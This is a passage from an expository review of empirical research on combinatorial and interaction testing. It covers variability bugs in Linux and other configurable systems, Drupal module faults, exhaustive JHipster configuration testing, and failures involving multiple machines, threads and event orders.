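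A larger and more representative collection would help, but real variability bugs take a long time to analyse. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors*, describe earlier datasets of variability-induced compilation errors as relatively small. They instead had a language model write 5,000 short programs and compiled every variant of each. These programs are useful for comparing bug-finding tools, but they can't show how many features real bugs tend to involve.

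### A bug with three features and a bug with five

One Linux bug of degree 3 affects computers with PA-RISC processors when two options are enabled: DISCONTIGMEM, which handles physical memory with gaps, and PROC_PAGE_MONITOR, which lets users inspect memory use by reading special files. Deller explains the crash in the patch message *parisc*. When a user reads one of these files, the kernel (the core of the operating system) scans all of memory, including areas that are physically unavailable. When it reached such an area, a function in the PA-RISC code raised a fatal error instead of returning a value.

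All three features are necessary. The faulty function is in the PA-RISC code, DISCONTIGMEM adds support for memory with gaps, and PROC_PAGE_MONITOR lets users reach the function. The failure also requires a machine with several separate areas of memory and someone to read the file, neither of which is a feature. In a study that varied hardware and user actions as well as features, the bug would have degree 5. A tester who built the right kernel would still miss the bug if they ran it on a machine with one block of memory.

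A bug of degree 5 affected 32-bit PowerPC processors. KPROBES is a debugging feature that modifies the kernel's code while the kernel is running. The kernel normally protects its own memory against writing, so it needs to lift that protection when KPROBES is on. On 32-bit PowerPC it didn't, so KPROBES couldn't make its changes.

Abal and colleagues count five features in the condition for this bug, but the conflict is between two functions, one that protects memory and one that rewrites it. The degree of a bug is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to understand, but a better guide to how easily testers will miss it, since this conflict appears only when all five features are set the right way.

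### Features that have to be absent

Of the 98 bugs, 49 occur only when at least one feature is off. Twenty of these require only that one feature be off, 25 require one feature off and one or more on, and four require at least two features off.

Disabling a feature can cause a bug because it often changes the remaining code. The Linux feature VLAN_8021Q, for example, handles network packets tagged for a virtual network. When it is disabled, the kernel replaces one of its functions with a stand-in that always raises a fatal error. The developers presumably thought that nothing would ever call the stand-in, but the kernel called it when a tagged packet arrived. Disabling this one feature was therefore enough to introduce the bug.

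In other cases, a feature relied on code that belonged to the missing feature. The Linux driver TWL4030_CORE used a pointer to a set of functions, but only the code for a second feature, OF_IRQ, set that pointer. With the driver on and OF_IRQ off, the kernel dereferenced a null pointer. Gheyi and colleagues adapt a similar example from BusyBox. The code for one option declared a variable whose type was defined only if a second option was on. With the first option on and the second off, the program didn't compile.

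Someone who checks pairs of installed components for conflicts has no reason to examine a component that isn't installed. Testing one configuration with as many features on as possible, a common approach for Linux, has the same weakness. Abal and colleagues find that it would catch 49 of their 98 bugs.

Running small groups of features in isolation does much better. If a tester could run every pair of features with all the others off, those runs would meet the conditions for 90 of the 98 bugs, because any feature that had to be off would already be off. The other eight bugs need three or more features on. This calculation ignores dependencies between features, which would rule out many of the runs. It also treats two of the degree-5 bugs as easy to trigger, since each needs one feature on and four off. Such a bug might occur when the first feature needs something that any one of the other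 four would supply.

A pair of components that works in isolation may fail in a larger system, where a third component can interfere. These bugs also imply that a pair can work in a large system and fail in a smaller one. Removing a component from a working system may therefore cause a failure, just as adding one may, so both changes need a new test. A pairwise covering array accounts for removals because it also tests each component of a pair without the other.

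### Switching off one feature at a time

The pattern of conditions suggests a simple testing strategy, called one-disabled, in which testers run the program once for each feature, with that feature off and all the others on. For the program with INCR and DECR, the test with DECR off passes and the test with INCR off crashes.

The strategy would trigger 94 of the 98 bugs. It catches the 45 bugs that need exactly one feature off, because one of the tests switches off that feature and leaves on any others the bug needs. It also catches the 49 bugs that only need features on, as long as at least one test leaves all of those features on. The four bugs it misses need two or more features off at once.

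Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski proposed this strategy in 2014, in *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, after finding that it would catch 40 of their 42 Linux bugs. They designed it after looking at those bugs, so it would naturally do well on them. The 55 bugs they later collected from Apache, BusyBox and Marlin are a fairer test, and the strategy would catch 53 of them. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Linux, although the researchers chose the later bugs in much the same way.

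For Linux, one-disabled testing could take up to 16,490 configurations, one for each feature. If features were independent, 18 tests would be enough to cover every pair of settings, according to the formula that Sarkar and Colbourn quote. Those tests would trigger all 83 bugs that need at most two settings, and some of the others by chance. Eighteen random configurations, with each feature enabled half the time, would trigger 94 or 95 of the 98 bugs on average.

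One-disabled testing looks very inefficient if dependencies between features are ignored. Some Linux features exclude each other, and many can be enabled only if several others are. A random choice of settings will almost certainly break one of these rules, and sampling without bias from the valid configurations is difficult. One-disabled testing is easier for tools to handle because it makes only small changes to a configuration that already works. According to Abal and colleagues, Medeiros and colleagues found that it could handle the whole Linux kernel while none of the t-way methods could, although t-way methods appeared to be the better choice for smaller systems.

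### Features from other parts of the system

At least 30 of the Linux bugs involved a feature from a different subsystem than the one where the bug occurred. In the TWL4030_CORE bug, for example, the error was in a driver, but one of the features involved belonged to the kernel's central code. Seven of the 18 BusyBox bugs also crossed subsystems. Apache and Marlin don't assign features to subsystems, so there is no comparable figure for them.

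Most Linux developers work on a single subsystem, so these bugs span code that different developers are responsible for. With the TWL4030_CORE bug, for example, a developer had apparently tried to fix a compilation error by making the driver depend on the central feature. This was the wrong fix, and a later one removed the dependency.

Developers may also be unable to see which features affect their code. The source file for one Bluetooth driver, ath3k, doesn't mention any features, so someone reading it would find no factors to list. But the file uses shared definitions, and once a tool expands them, the result contains thousands of conditions that involve about 400 features.

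The 98 bugs involve 155 features, 139 of which occur in only one bug, so testers also could not save effort by concentrating on a few troublesome features. Apache's shared memory feature recurs most often, in five bugs, and four of those concern a single experimental module.

### Interaction faults in Drupal

Drupal is a framework for building websites from modules that add functions such as comments, forums or image handling. In *Variability Testing in the Wild*, Sánchez, Segura and colleagues studied 47 of its modules, which can form about 2.1 billion valid configurations. They counted the faults that users and developers reported for version 7.23 over two years, leaving out duplicates and any that developers couldn't reproduce.

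There were 3,392 faults in total, 160 of which involved more than one module. The paper's abstract gives 3,392 as the number of single-module faults, but the detailed results show that this figure includes the 160.

| Modules involved | Faults | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,232 | 95.3% |
| 2 | 132 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 25 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 100% |

The researchers looked for interaction faults by searching each module's reports for the names of other modules. They found 434 candidates and checked them by hand. In one report, a user had added a rule that displayed a message whenever someone viewed a comment. Every page with a new comment then stopped working, and only switching off the Comment module brought the pages back. The researchers treated this as a possible fault between the Rules and Comment modules.

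The researchers acknowledge that this method can miss an interaction if the person who reported it did not name the second module. It also ignores missing modules and settings inside a module, but it counts some modules present in every Drupal site, such as Node and User. A fault that involves Node and one optional module counts as an interaction of two, although a tester can only choose whether to switch on the optional one. The Drupal figures therefore measure how many components are involved in a fault more directly than how many conditions trigger it.

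Interaction faults are much more common in modules that others build on. In Drupal 7.23, Node had 23 interaction faults and 24 faults of its own, and User had 22 interaction faults and 19 of its own. WebForm had 292 faults of its own and no interaction faults. So interaction faults could make up more than 4.7% of faults, the overall share, in a new system where most components rely on a few common ones.

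Sánchez and colleagues also generated 13 configurations that covered every pair of modules, and reported that these detected all 3,392 faults, including the 28 that involved three or four modules. They counted a fault as detected if one configuration contained all the modules involved, without running Drupal. Drupal has no modules that exclude each other, so by that standard a single site with all 47 modules on would also detect every fault. The result shows that a few large configurations can easily bring several modules together, but it is little evidence that anyone would notice a fault, and it would not hold for faults that occur only when a module is missing.

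### Why interactions are 58% of one collection and under 5% of the other

Interaction bugs are 57 of the 98 in the first collection (58%), but only 160 of 3,392 in Drupal (about 5%). Most of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the bugs. Abal and colleagues searched for fixes that mentioned configuration, which leaves out most ordinary mistakes. A developer who fixes a simple calculation error in a Linux driver, for example, has little reason to mention any options, so the search would be unlikely to find it. Sánchez and colleagues started from all the accepted reports, so their total would include a calculation error inside one module, counted as a single-module fault.

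The number of interactions found also depends on the size of the units. A Drupal module averages about 7,100 lines of code, while a feature averages about 850 lines in Linux and about 50 in Marlin. Two pieces of code that conflict inside one Drupal module might belong to two different features in Linux. Someone who divided Drupal into smaller features would therefore find more interactions in the same software.

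An engineer therefore cannot use either percentage to predict how common composition faults will be in a new system. The collections differ less in how many parts each interaction bug involves. Pairs account for 61% of the interaction bugs in the first collection and 83% in Drupal, and pairs and triples together account for 91% and 98%. These figures are the relevant ones for an engineer who has already tested every component alone, and they support testing triples more strongly than the overall shares do. In Drupal, single modules and pairs account for 99% of all faults, but more than one in six interaction faults involve three or more modules.

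## Testing every configuration of JHipster, and what sampling finds

Bug records include only the failures that someone noticed, reproduced and diagnosed. Researchers can avoid this bias if a program has few enough configurations to test them all, because they then see every failure their tests can detect. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, did this with JHipster, a popular tool that generates web applications. The user chooses options such as a database, a build tool and a login method, and JHipster writes an application that combines them. Many of these options are ready-made parts, so JHipster is closer to a library of components than Linux is.

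### Building 26,256 applications

The version of JHipster that Halin and colleagues tested has 48 options and 15 rules for combining them, which allow 162,508 configurations. They reduced these to 26,256, partly by leaving out Oracle databases, which are hard to automate, and applications that have only a server or only a client. They generated each application, compiled it, built it and ran the tests that JHipster supplies with the code. Two people spent four months writing the test system, and the run then took 80 machines four nights, or 4,376 hours of computing time.

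The test covered every configuration, but not all of the code or every possible input. On average, the tests ran 45% of the lines of Java and 32% of the lines of JavaScript, and all applications of a given type used the same sample data. The tests could therefore have missed a fault that needs an unusual input. The degrees below count only configuration options.

More than a third of the applications (9,376, or 35.7%) failed to compile or build. JHipster's lead developer confirmed that this was a stable release, and the project's own tests had found nothing wrong with it.

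### From 9,376 failures to six faults

One fault can make thousands of configurations fail, so Halin and colleagues had to work out which failures had the same cause. They used association-rule learning, which searches a table of results for combinations of features that go with a particular outcome. In their example of six configurations, two of the four that use the build tool Gradle fail, as do two of the three that use the database MariaDB. Both configurations that combine Gradle with MariaDB fail, so the rule "MariaDB with Gradle leads to failure" is always right in this example, while "Gradle leads to failure" is right only half the time.

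They kept only rules that were always right. They searched for rules with one, two or three features and found five, all with two. They then examined 200 rules with four features and found one more fault. The table gives the number of configurations matching each rule, calculated from the published percentages, and the number of failures they attribute to each fault.

| Features in the rule | Configurations that match | Failures attributed |
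|---|---|---|
| MariaDB, Gradle | 4,248 | 3,519 |
| UAA login server, Docker | 1,792 | 1,703 |
| UAA login server, Ehcache | 576 | 1,667 |
| MariaDB, Docker, single-program design, no search engine | 1,468 | 1,468 |
| UAA login server, no database cache | 640 | 649 |
| MongoDB, social login | 128 | 128 |

These are ordinary composition faults. MariaDB and Gradle each work with other choices, but JHipster's template for Gradle left out a library that MariaDB needs. The fault with MongoDB, another database, came from a missing import in one file, and the omission matters only when the user also enables login through social networks.

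The degrees of two of the faults are less certain because the paper's text and its rules give different conditions. Halin and colleagues write that the Ehcache failure occurs when people deploy the application without Docker, which would be a third condition. The rule may leave this condition out because applications that combine the UAA server with Docker fail anyway. For the fault with no database cache, the text lists OAuth2 login, an SQL database and Docker, which differ from the conditions in the rule. If the text is right in both cases, three faults have degree 2, two have degree 3 and one has degree 4.

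### The unexplained failures

The six faults explain 97.4% of the failures (9,134 of 9,376) by Halin and colleagues' own counts, not the 99.1% they state. The 242 unexplained failures are 0.9% of all the configurations tested, so the 99.1% probably comes from dividing by the wrong total. The rules alone match at most 8,852 configurations, or 94% of the failures, mainly because the Ehcache rule matches only about a third of the failures attributed to that fault.

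The 242 failures matter because nobody searched for rules with more than four features. A fault that needs seven on/off settings would break about one configuration in 128, or 205 of the 26,256, so the 242 could include one. But Halin and colleagues read all the logs for these failures and attributed them to the test system, citing network problems and unidentified errors in the setup of the build tools. This is plausible, because network errors had also caused 2,325 false failures, which disappeared when they ran those configurations again. A fault involving more than four features is unlikely, but it can't be ruled out because some of the errors were unidentified.

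Explained failures could also hide other faults. If an application doesn't compile, it can't be run to find later failures, so a fault that occurs only with MongoDB, social login and several other features would go unnoticed until someone fixed the missing import.

The study found no fault above degree 4, but it found only six faults, which is too few to estimate well how common higher-degree faults are. By the calculation used earlier for NIST's data, finding none among six is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 39% of faults having a degree above 4. The study is more useful as a check on the bug records, because Halin and colleagues deliberately didn't report the faults they found and waited to see whether users would.

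Users found nearly all of the six faults. Developers fixed four of them within about six weeks of the release and the four-feature fault after about 14 weeks. They already knew about the remaining one, which involved a login server still in beta. Halin and colleagues conclude that bug trackers give a good approximation of the faults that exist. This supports the evidence from bug reports, at least for popular software and for faults that break many configurations. Even the rarest of the six broke 128 configurations, and rarer faults could take much longer to find. The later fix for the four-feature fault also fits the suspicion that high-degree faults are slower to reach the records, although it is only one case.

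### What small samples find

Halin and colleagues knew the result for every configuration, so they could determine exactly what any smaller set of tests would have found. They generated one covering array for each value of t and compared it with the average of 100 random samples of the same size.

| Method | Tests | Faults found | Random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single feature (1-way) | 8 | 2 | 2.18 |
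| The project's own choice | 12 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Every pair (2-way) | 41 | 5 | 4.49 |
| Every triple (3-way) | 126 | 6 | 5.28 |
| Every group of four (4-way) | 374 | 6 | 5.58 |

Testing every pair found five of the six faults with 41 configurations (0.16% of the total), and testing every triple found all six with 126 (0.48%). At about ten minutes per configuration, testing the pairs would take roughly seven hours of computing time and testing the triples 21 hours.

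The project's own 12 configurations were more useful than their score of zero suggests. Developers ran them after every code change, so before the release they would normally have fixed any fault that made one of them fail. The zero does show that repeatedly passing the same few tests is weak evidence that other configurations work. The developers had chosen popular combinations, and fewer than 20% of installations used Gradle, which was involved in the most common fault.

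JHipster's developers had sensible reasons for this choice. They told Halin and colleagues that a random sample might miss a problem in a very popular option and force an emergency release, while a problem in a rare option does much less harm. The share of users affected was probably well below the 36% of configurations that failed.

The arrays for pairs, triples and groups of four beat random samples of the same size by only 0.4 to 0.7 faults on average, and the 1-way array did slightly worse than random. Halin and colleagues also cite Arcuri and Briand, who showed that random tests may do better than other methods when no rules restrict which options can go together. But these averages don't show how much the chance of finding a fault with random tests varies from fault to fault. The fault with MongoDB and social login occurs in only 0.5% of configurations, so 41 random tests have an 18%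 chance of finding it and 126 have a 46% chance. The four-feature fault occurs in 5.6% of configurations, so 126 random tests are almost certain to find it.

Random testing was thus most likely to miss a fault of degree 2. Random tests find a fault more easily when a larger share of configurations trigger it. Degree is only a rough guide to that share when options have many alternatives or restrictions. The main advantage of a pairwise array over random testing is that it includes every allowed pair, however rare.

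Samples of configurations chosen to differ from one another as much as possible found 2.82 faults with 12 tests and 4.70 with 41, slightly more than random samples did. Larger samples of this kind found no more, with 4.66 faults in 126 tests and 4.62 in 374.

### Faults that need more factors than the tests cover

The three-way array found the four-feature fault although nothing guaranteed that it would. This is an example of incidental coverage.

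A simple calculation shows how much of it to expect. Suppose a fault needs d particular on/off settings and each test sets every switch at random. A test has a 1 in 2 chance of getting each setting right, so it triggers the fault with probability 2^−d. The chance that at least one of n tests triggers it is

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-d}\right)^n .$$

For the sample sizes in the JHipster study, this gives:

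| Settings the fault needs | 12 tests | 41 tests | 126 tests | 374 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 54% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 | 17% | 48% | 86% | over 99% |
| 8 | 5% | 15% | 39% | 77% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

Small test sets therefore find many faults of moderately high degree by chance, which is one reason a tester needn't know the highest degree exactly. If a few faults need five or six settings, a set of 126 tests will probably trigger most of them anyway. But the chance falls quickly at higher degrees. For a 95% chance of triggering a fault, a tester needs about 190 random tests for a fault of degree 6 and about 3,070 for one of degree 10.

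A covering array does a little better than this formula suggests, because its rows repeat fewer combinations. The four-test array shown earlier for components A, B and C includes half of the possible triples, while four random tests would include 41% on average. Qin and colleagues describe tuple density, which is an array's strength t plus the fraction of (t+1)-way combinations it includes. For the four-test array, this is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Testers can use the measure to choose between two arrays of the same strength and size.

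The formula overestimates the chance of triggering a fault when factors have more than two values. With three values each, a fault of degree 6 occurs in only one of the 729 combinations of its six factors, and the chance that 126 random tests trigger it drops from 86% to 16%. Rules about which options can be combined also make the formula less accurate. It predicts that a two-feature fault will occur in 25% of all configurations, but in JHipster the most common occurred in 16% and the rarest in 0.5%. The prediction for the four-feature fault was much closer, at 6.3% compared with an actual 5.6%.

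The formula also assumes that the switches are set independently and that each is on in half the tests. If testers usually leave most components off, as they might when each one takes a lot of resources to run, a fault that needs six components on will appear in far fewer than one test in 64.

### Why one-disabled testing did badly

One-disabled testing, which switches off one feature at a time, would trigger 94 of the 98 bugs that Abal and colleagues collected. In JHipster, its 34 tests found only 2.4 of the six faults on average. A random sample of 34 configurations should find a little over four, judging by how many failures each fault caused.

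Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of features involved. Most features in Abal and colleagues' programs are switches, and a tester can often leave nearly all of them on. JHipster's features are largely alternatives. An application uses either Gradle or Maven and has one main database, so more than one configuration can fit the description "everything on except one feature". There are 922 such configurations, about 27 for each feature switched off. Halin and colleagues picked one at random for each feature and repeated this 1,000 times. Testing all 922 still missed one of the faults.

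A comparison of ten sampling algorithms by Medeiros and colleagues shows how much that choice matters. They used 135 known configuration faults from 24 open-source C programs. When several configurations fitted a strategy, they took the first valid one returned by a solver, a program that finds settings that obey all the rules. A solver always returns the same configuration first, so its internal order can determine whether a strategy appears to work.

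Medeiros and colleagues concluded that two tests, one with as many features on as possible and one with as many off as possible, were a good compromise between effort and faults found. Halin and colleagues tried the same strategy on JHipster. The two tests found no faults when they were the solver's first choices, and 0.67 on average when they were chosen at random. Finding 0.67 faults with two tests is efficient, but it misses most of JHipster's faults.

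The figure of 94 out of 98 is also a best case, because it assumes that a tester can switch on all the other features and that no other fault gets in the way. A Linux example in *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) shows how the second assumption can fail. The TWL4030_CORE driver described earlier crashes when the feature OF_IRQ is off. In the paper's simplified version of the code, the program also fails to compile if the driver, OF_DEVICE and SPARC are all on.

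The one-disabled test that switches off OF_IRQ leaves those three features on, so the program doesn't compile and the crash can't appear. The tests that switch off OF_DEVICE or SPARC do compile, but they leave OF_IRQ on, which prevents the crash. One-disabled testing would therefore find the compilation error but miss the crash until someone fixed the error and ran the tests again. A tester who switched off both OF_IRQ and SPARC would see the crash immediately.

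Other studies also disagree about the simplest strategies but agree more about t-way testing with small values of t. Halin and colleagues report that Souto and colleagues found one-disabled testing a good compromise for eight small product lines but preferred other strategies for GCC. Medeiros and colleagues found pairwise testing efficient, and Apel and colleagues found that 3-way testing gave the best balance between time and faults found in six C and Java programs. Because of this agreement, t-way testing is the safer choice for a new system if testers can generate the arrays. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that a six-way sample for Linux would contain up to 500,000 configurations.

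Testers who can read the code can use it to judge which combinations are more likely to be faulty. Nguyen and colleagues built a tool that looks for variables and functions that several features share. For example, if one feature sets a variable and another uses it, a configuration with only the second feature is worth testing early. On a public database of Linux bugs that depend on configuration, the tool put a faulty configuration among the first three to be tested in 78% of cases, compared with 26% for a random order. So recording what each component reads and writes may be as useful for finding interactions as running more tests.

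### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

The JHipster study compared only a few arrays on one program. Qin and colleagues examined more broadly whether test sets that cover more combinations find more faults. They report generating 295,624 test sets for eight programs, but their counts for each program add up to 270,424. They made 32 test scenarios by varying how many of each program's options the tests included. For each test set, they calculated more than ten quality measures and compared them with the share of faults the tests detected.

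They conclude that the best predictor of fault detection was 3-way coverage, the share of allowed three-way combinations that appear in at least one test. On average, it explained about 59% of the variation (R² = 0.59), but this ranged from almost none for some scenarios with the compression program gzip to 95% for one with the search tool grep.

It is less clear that 3-way coverage is the best predictor. A weighted combination of coverage at several strengths had a slightly higher average R², at 0.60. Qin and colleagues prefer 3-way coverage partly because it did better on a second measure of correlation, but the values they print for the weighted combination on that measure are identical to its R² values, which suggests a copying error.

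The kinds of faults also limit the result. Qin and colleagues planted 715 faults in five of the programs, all command-line tools, by making small changes to the code, such as replacing an operator. The other three programs, BusyBox, Drupal and Linux, contributed 197 real faults. The researchers represented each real fault as one or more combinations of settings and counted it as detected if a test contained one of them. Because detection was defined this way, a measure of how many combinations a test set covers will predict it fairly well. For the randomly generated test sets, the average R² for 3-way coverage was 0.64 in these three programs and 0.56 in the five where the researchers ran the code.

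A more serious problem is that Qin and colleagues analysed sets of 2 to 50 tests together. A set of 50 covers more combinations than a set of 5 and also finds more faults, so coverage would correlate with detection even if choosing combinations carefully had no benefit. Comparing sets of the same size would be fairer.

The size of the test sets may also explain why three-way coverage did best. Ten random tests of on/off options cover about 94% of pairs, 74% of triples and 48% of groups of four, and 50 tests cover practically all the pairs, so pairwise coverage soon stops distinguishing between test sets. Qin and colleagues give this explanation, but they also take the result as consistent with NIST's finding that most faults need only two or three factors. The result supports that finding only weakly, because a different measure would distinguish larger test sets best, even if the faults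 were the same.

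## Failures counted by machine, thread and whole system

Most of the studies so far count settings, not components. In many composites the components run at the same time and exchange messages, so a failure can also depend on how many of them are running and on the order of events. Researchers have measured both factors in distributed systems, which spread one service over many machines, and in multithreaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions (threads) at the same time in shared memory.

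### Machines and events in five distributed systems

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, five widely used systems for storing or processing large amounts of data. They sampled the failures randomly from a pool of 17,216 reports, keeping only severe failures that developers had confirmed and resolved. They excluded cases where the same person had reported the problem and taken on the repair, since these tend to come from testing. Two researchers examined each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of the 198.

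For each failure, they worked out the smallest number of machines and of input events needed to cause it. An input event is something a tester could bring about, such as a client writing a file, a service starting or a machine losing its network connection.

| At most | Machines | Input events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |
| 4 | not reported | 95% |

These systems usually run on many machines, yet only 2% of the failures needed more than three machines to occur, and all but one needed fewer than ten. These percentages are more trustworthy than those from the hand-picked Linux collection because the failures were sampled at random, although the sample still contains only failures that someone reported and resolved. Yuan and colleagues point out that large clusters fail more often because they run more varied work and have more things that can go wrong.

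Many of these machines run copies of the same program. Cassandra's machines are all peers, and an HDFS cluster has a coordinator and many storage machines that all do the same job. If a failure needs three storage machines, any three will do, so a small test cluster can stand in for one with thousands. By contrast, a library of forty different components has 9,880 possible groups of three, and a fault may affect only one of them. Copies of one program also normally use the same units and file formats, so they are unlikely to have the mismatches that arise between separately written parts.

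Most of the failures (77%) needed at least two events, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those. So about two thirds of all the failures depended on order, a factor NIST's researchers excluded from their strongest claims.

About a quarter of the failures (24%) happened only when a machine was unreachable. A tester who treats each component only as present or absent would miss these, because the component has to be present and then stop responding. In 92% of the 48 catastrophic failures in the sample, which affected all or most users, error-handling code responded wrongly to an error that need not have been serious. Tests that run only healthy components together never reach that code. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of it would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

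### A failure with three machines and four events

HBase divides its tables into regions. Each region server handles some of the regions, and a master decides which server handles which. A server records every write in a log, so that the data can be recovered if the server dies. In one failure that Yuan and colleagues traced, HBase lost new data in the following way:

1. A network error cuts off a region server, and the master treats it as dead.
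2. The master begins to recover the server's data from its log.
3. The server comes back online.
4. The server closes its log and starts a new one, which is a routine operation.
5. A client writes data to the server, which records the writes in the new log.
6. The master, which has recovered only the old log, gives the region to a second server.
7. The second server doesn't have the client's new writes, so they are lost.

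Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are input events, and each is ordinary on its own. When the developers fixed the fault, they wrote a test that reproduces the failure on one computer with three processes, representing the master and two region servers. The three processes run only two different programs, so a count of distinct components would be even lower.

The test must still produce the four events in the right order, and the writes must arrive before the master reassigns the region. A covering array with columns for "network error", "new log" and "client write" would include a row with all three, but the row wouldn't specify their order, so a tester could run it many times without triggering the data loss.

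Most failures in the sample were easier to reproduce than this one. About 74% always occurred once the right events happened in the right order. Of the remaining 51 failures, 27 depended on whether an input event arrived before or after some internal step, as in the HBase example. Most of the other 24 depended on how threads interleaved.

### Threads and memory accesses

*Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and OpenOffice. Such bugs appear only when threads take their steps in a particular order. In one MySQL bug, a thread checks that a pointer is not empty and then uses it to print text. If a second thread clears the pointer between the check and the use, the program crashes. This failure requires two threads and three memory accesses in the order check, clear, use.

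*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar count for 200 bugs fixed between 2019 and 2023.

| Threads needed | Four applications | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 28 |
| 2 | 94 | 169 |
| More than 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Depends on an event outside the program | 2 | not counted separately |

At most two threads were enough to trigger 96% of the application bugs and 98.5% of the kernel bugs, even though the server programs can run hundreds of threads. Lu and colleagues explain that most threads interact closely with only a few others. A heavy load makes these bugs more likely to appear because threads compete more and switch more often, but they still usually involve only two threads.

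The kernel figure would be higher if interrupt handlers counted as participants. A handler is the code the kernel runs when hardware interrupts a thread, which can happen at almost any point. Gong and colleagues don't count handlers as threads, although 55 of their bugs (27.5%) need an interrupt. One of these bugs involves two threads and a handler. The first thread holds lock A, and the second holds lock B while it waits for A. An interrupt then pauses the first thread, and the handler tries to take lock B, so none of the three can continue.

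If each of the 55 bugs gained one participant, the share that needs at most two would fall from 98.5% to somewhere between roughly 71% and 85%, depending on how many of the 55 are now counted as single-thread bugs. This may overcorrect, because some of the interrupted threads probably play no other part in the bug. Even so, the calculation shows that a count of components can depend heavily on what the researchers call a component.

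These studies also include a few failures that occur only with many machines or threads. One Redis cluster hung when over 1,024 machines were involved and client connections exceeded the operating system's limit. MySQL kept crashing with 2,048 worker threads because its developers hadn't expected so much work when they set a time limit on waiting for locks. A change to Linux's memory management sped up work with 2 to 20 threads but caused severe slowdowns with hundreds. Each study has one such case, which makes three among 503 failures and bugs. Such cases are probably under-represented, because few testers or researchers can run a system at that size to diagnose the problem. Another of the application bugs was a deadlock among three threads, each waiting for the next, and such a cycle can in principle involve any number of threads.

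As with the earlier bug records, simple cases may be over-represented. Lu and colleagues selected reports that clearly explained the cause, and they note that people under-report concurrency bugs because they are hard to reproduce. The kernel study partly avoids this problem because it started from the record of code changes. Only 7.5% of its bugs came with a way to reproduce them, and of the 85 bugs with a known origin, developers had found 56 by hand, through code review, in-house testing or debugging. So the low thread counts aren't just a result of studying failures that are easy to repeat. But someone reading code would presumably still notice a conflict between two threads more easily than one among five.

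The number of steps is higher than the number of threads. Lu and colleagues counted the memory accesses, or for deadlocks the lock operations, that had to occur in a certain order. Two steps were enough for 30% of the 105 bugs, three for 81% and four for 92%. The other eight bugs needed more.

### Covering the orders of events

Testers can apply t-way coverage to the order of events as well as to settings. A set of test sequences has t-way sequence coverage if, for any t events, every allowed order of those events appears in at least one sequence, possibly with other events in between.

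One example is an HDFS failure from Yuan and colleagues' study. A user uploads a file while only one storage machine is running. The coordinator lists the data for later copying as version 100. The user then adds to the file, and the storage machine changes the version to 101, but the coordinator's list still has 100. When a second storage machine starts, the coordinator tells the first to send version 100 to the second. The first machine rejects the request because the version numbers don't match. The data therefore still has only one copy, which may later be lost.

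The failure involves three events: upload, append and start. Three events have six possible orders, but only three are allowed here because nobody can append to a file before uploading it. Only upload, append, start should cause the failure, since the version number then changes while the data is still waiting for a second machine. Two-way sequence coverage is enough to find it because some sequence must put append before start. Upload has to come before append, so that sequence contains all three events in the harmful order. Limits on the order of events can therefore make a failure easier to find than its number of events suggests.

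In the general case, suppose a system has n events that each happen once and can come in any order. There are n! complete orders, or 3,628,800 for ten events. Two sequences are enough to cover every pair, because any sequence and its reverse put each pair in both orders. For larger groups, the argument about random tests that gave a bound for covering arrays also works here. A random sequence has a chance of 1/t! of putting t particular events in a particular order, so the expected number of orders still missing after N sequences is

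$$\binom{n}{t}\, t! \left(1 - \frac{1}{t!}\right)^N .$$

Once this falls below 1, some set of N sequences must cover everything. The table shows how many sequences are enough by this argument, though a careful design may need fewer.

| Events | All possible orders | Every pair | Every triple | Every group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 2 | 37 | 201 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2 | 49 | 275 |
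| 40 | 8.2 × 10^47 | 2 | 61 | 344 |

As with settings, the number of sequences needed depends only slightly on the number of events but heavily on the size of the group. Covering every order of t events takes at least t! sequences, which is 6 for triples, 24 for groups of four and 120 for groups of five.

These numbers usually understate how many runs sequence coverage needs. If settings matter as well as order, the simplest plan is to run every sequence on every configuration, so 49 sequences and 100 configurations would require 4,900 runs. The details of each event also matter. A write may cause a failure only if it goes to a particular block of data, and Yuan and colleagues describe the resulting number of possible events as immense.

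Some failures occur only when the same event happens twice, so a sequence that contains each event once can't reproduce them. In one HBase failure, the master assigned a region to a server, which opened it and then died. The master then assigned the region to another server, and when that server opened it too, an error handler shut down the whole cluster.

The guarantee is also weaker for event sequences than for settings, because a test can contain the required events in the right order and still pass if another event in between undoes their effect. In the HDFS example, this could happen if something caused the coordinator to refresh its list before the second machine started.

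The same reasoning applies to memory accesses, but the numbers are much larger. Two threads with 100 accesses each can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 ways. There are about 57 million groups of four accesses that include both threads, with about 276 million possible orders within them in total. Lu and colleagues describe the difference as a reduction from exponential to polynomial growth. They also warn that making a program follow a chosen order is hard, because testers must control its input and many of its other accesses.

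### Failures between separately built systems

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines failures in which two or more independently developed systems each behave correctly by their own specifications but fail together. Such failures caused 11 of 55 incidents (20%) at the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This suggests that composition faults cause serious trouble in practice, although the public reports gave few details and the researchers had to use their judgement to classify the incidents.

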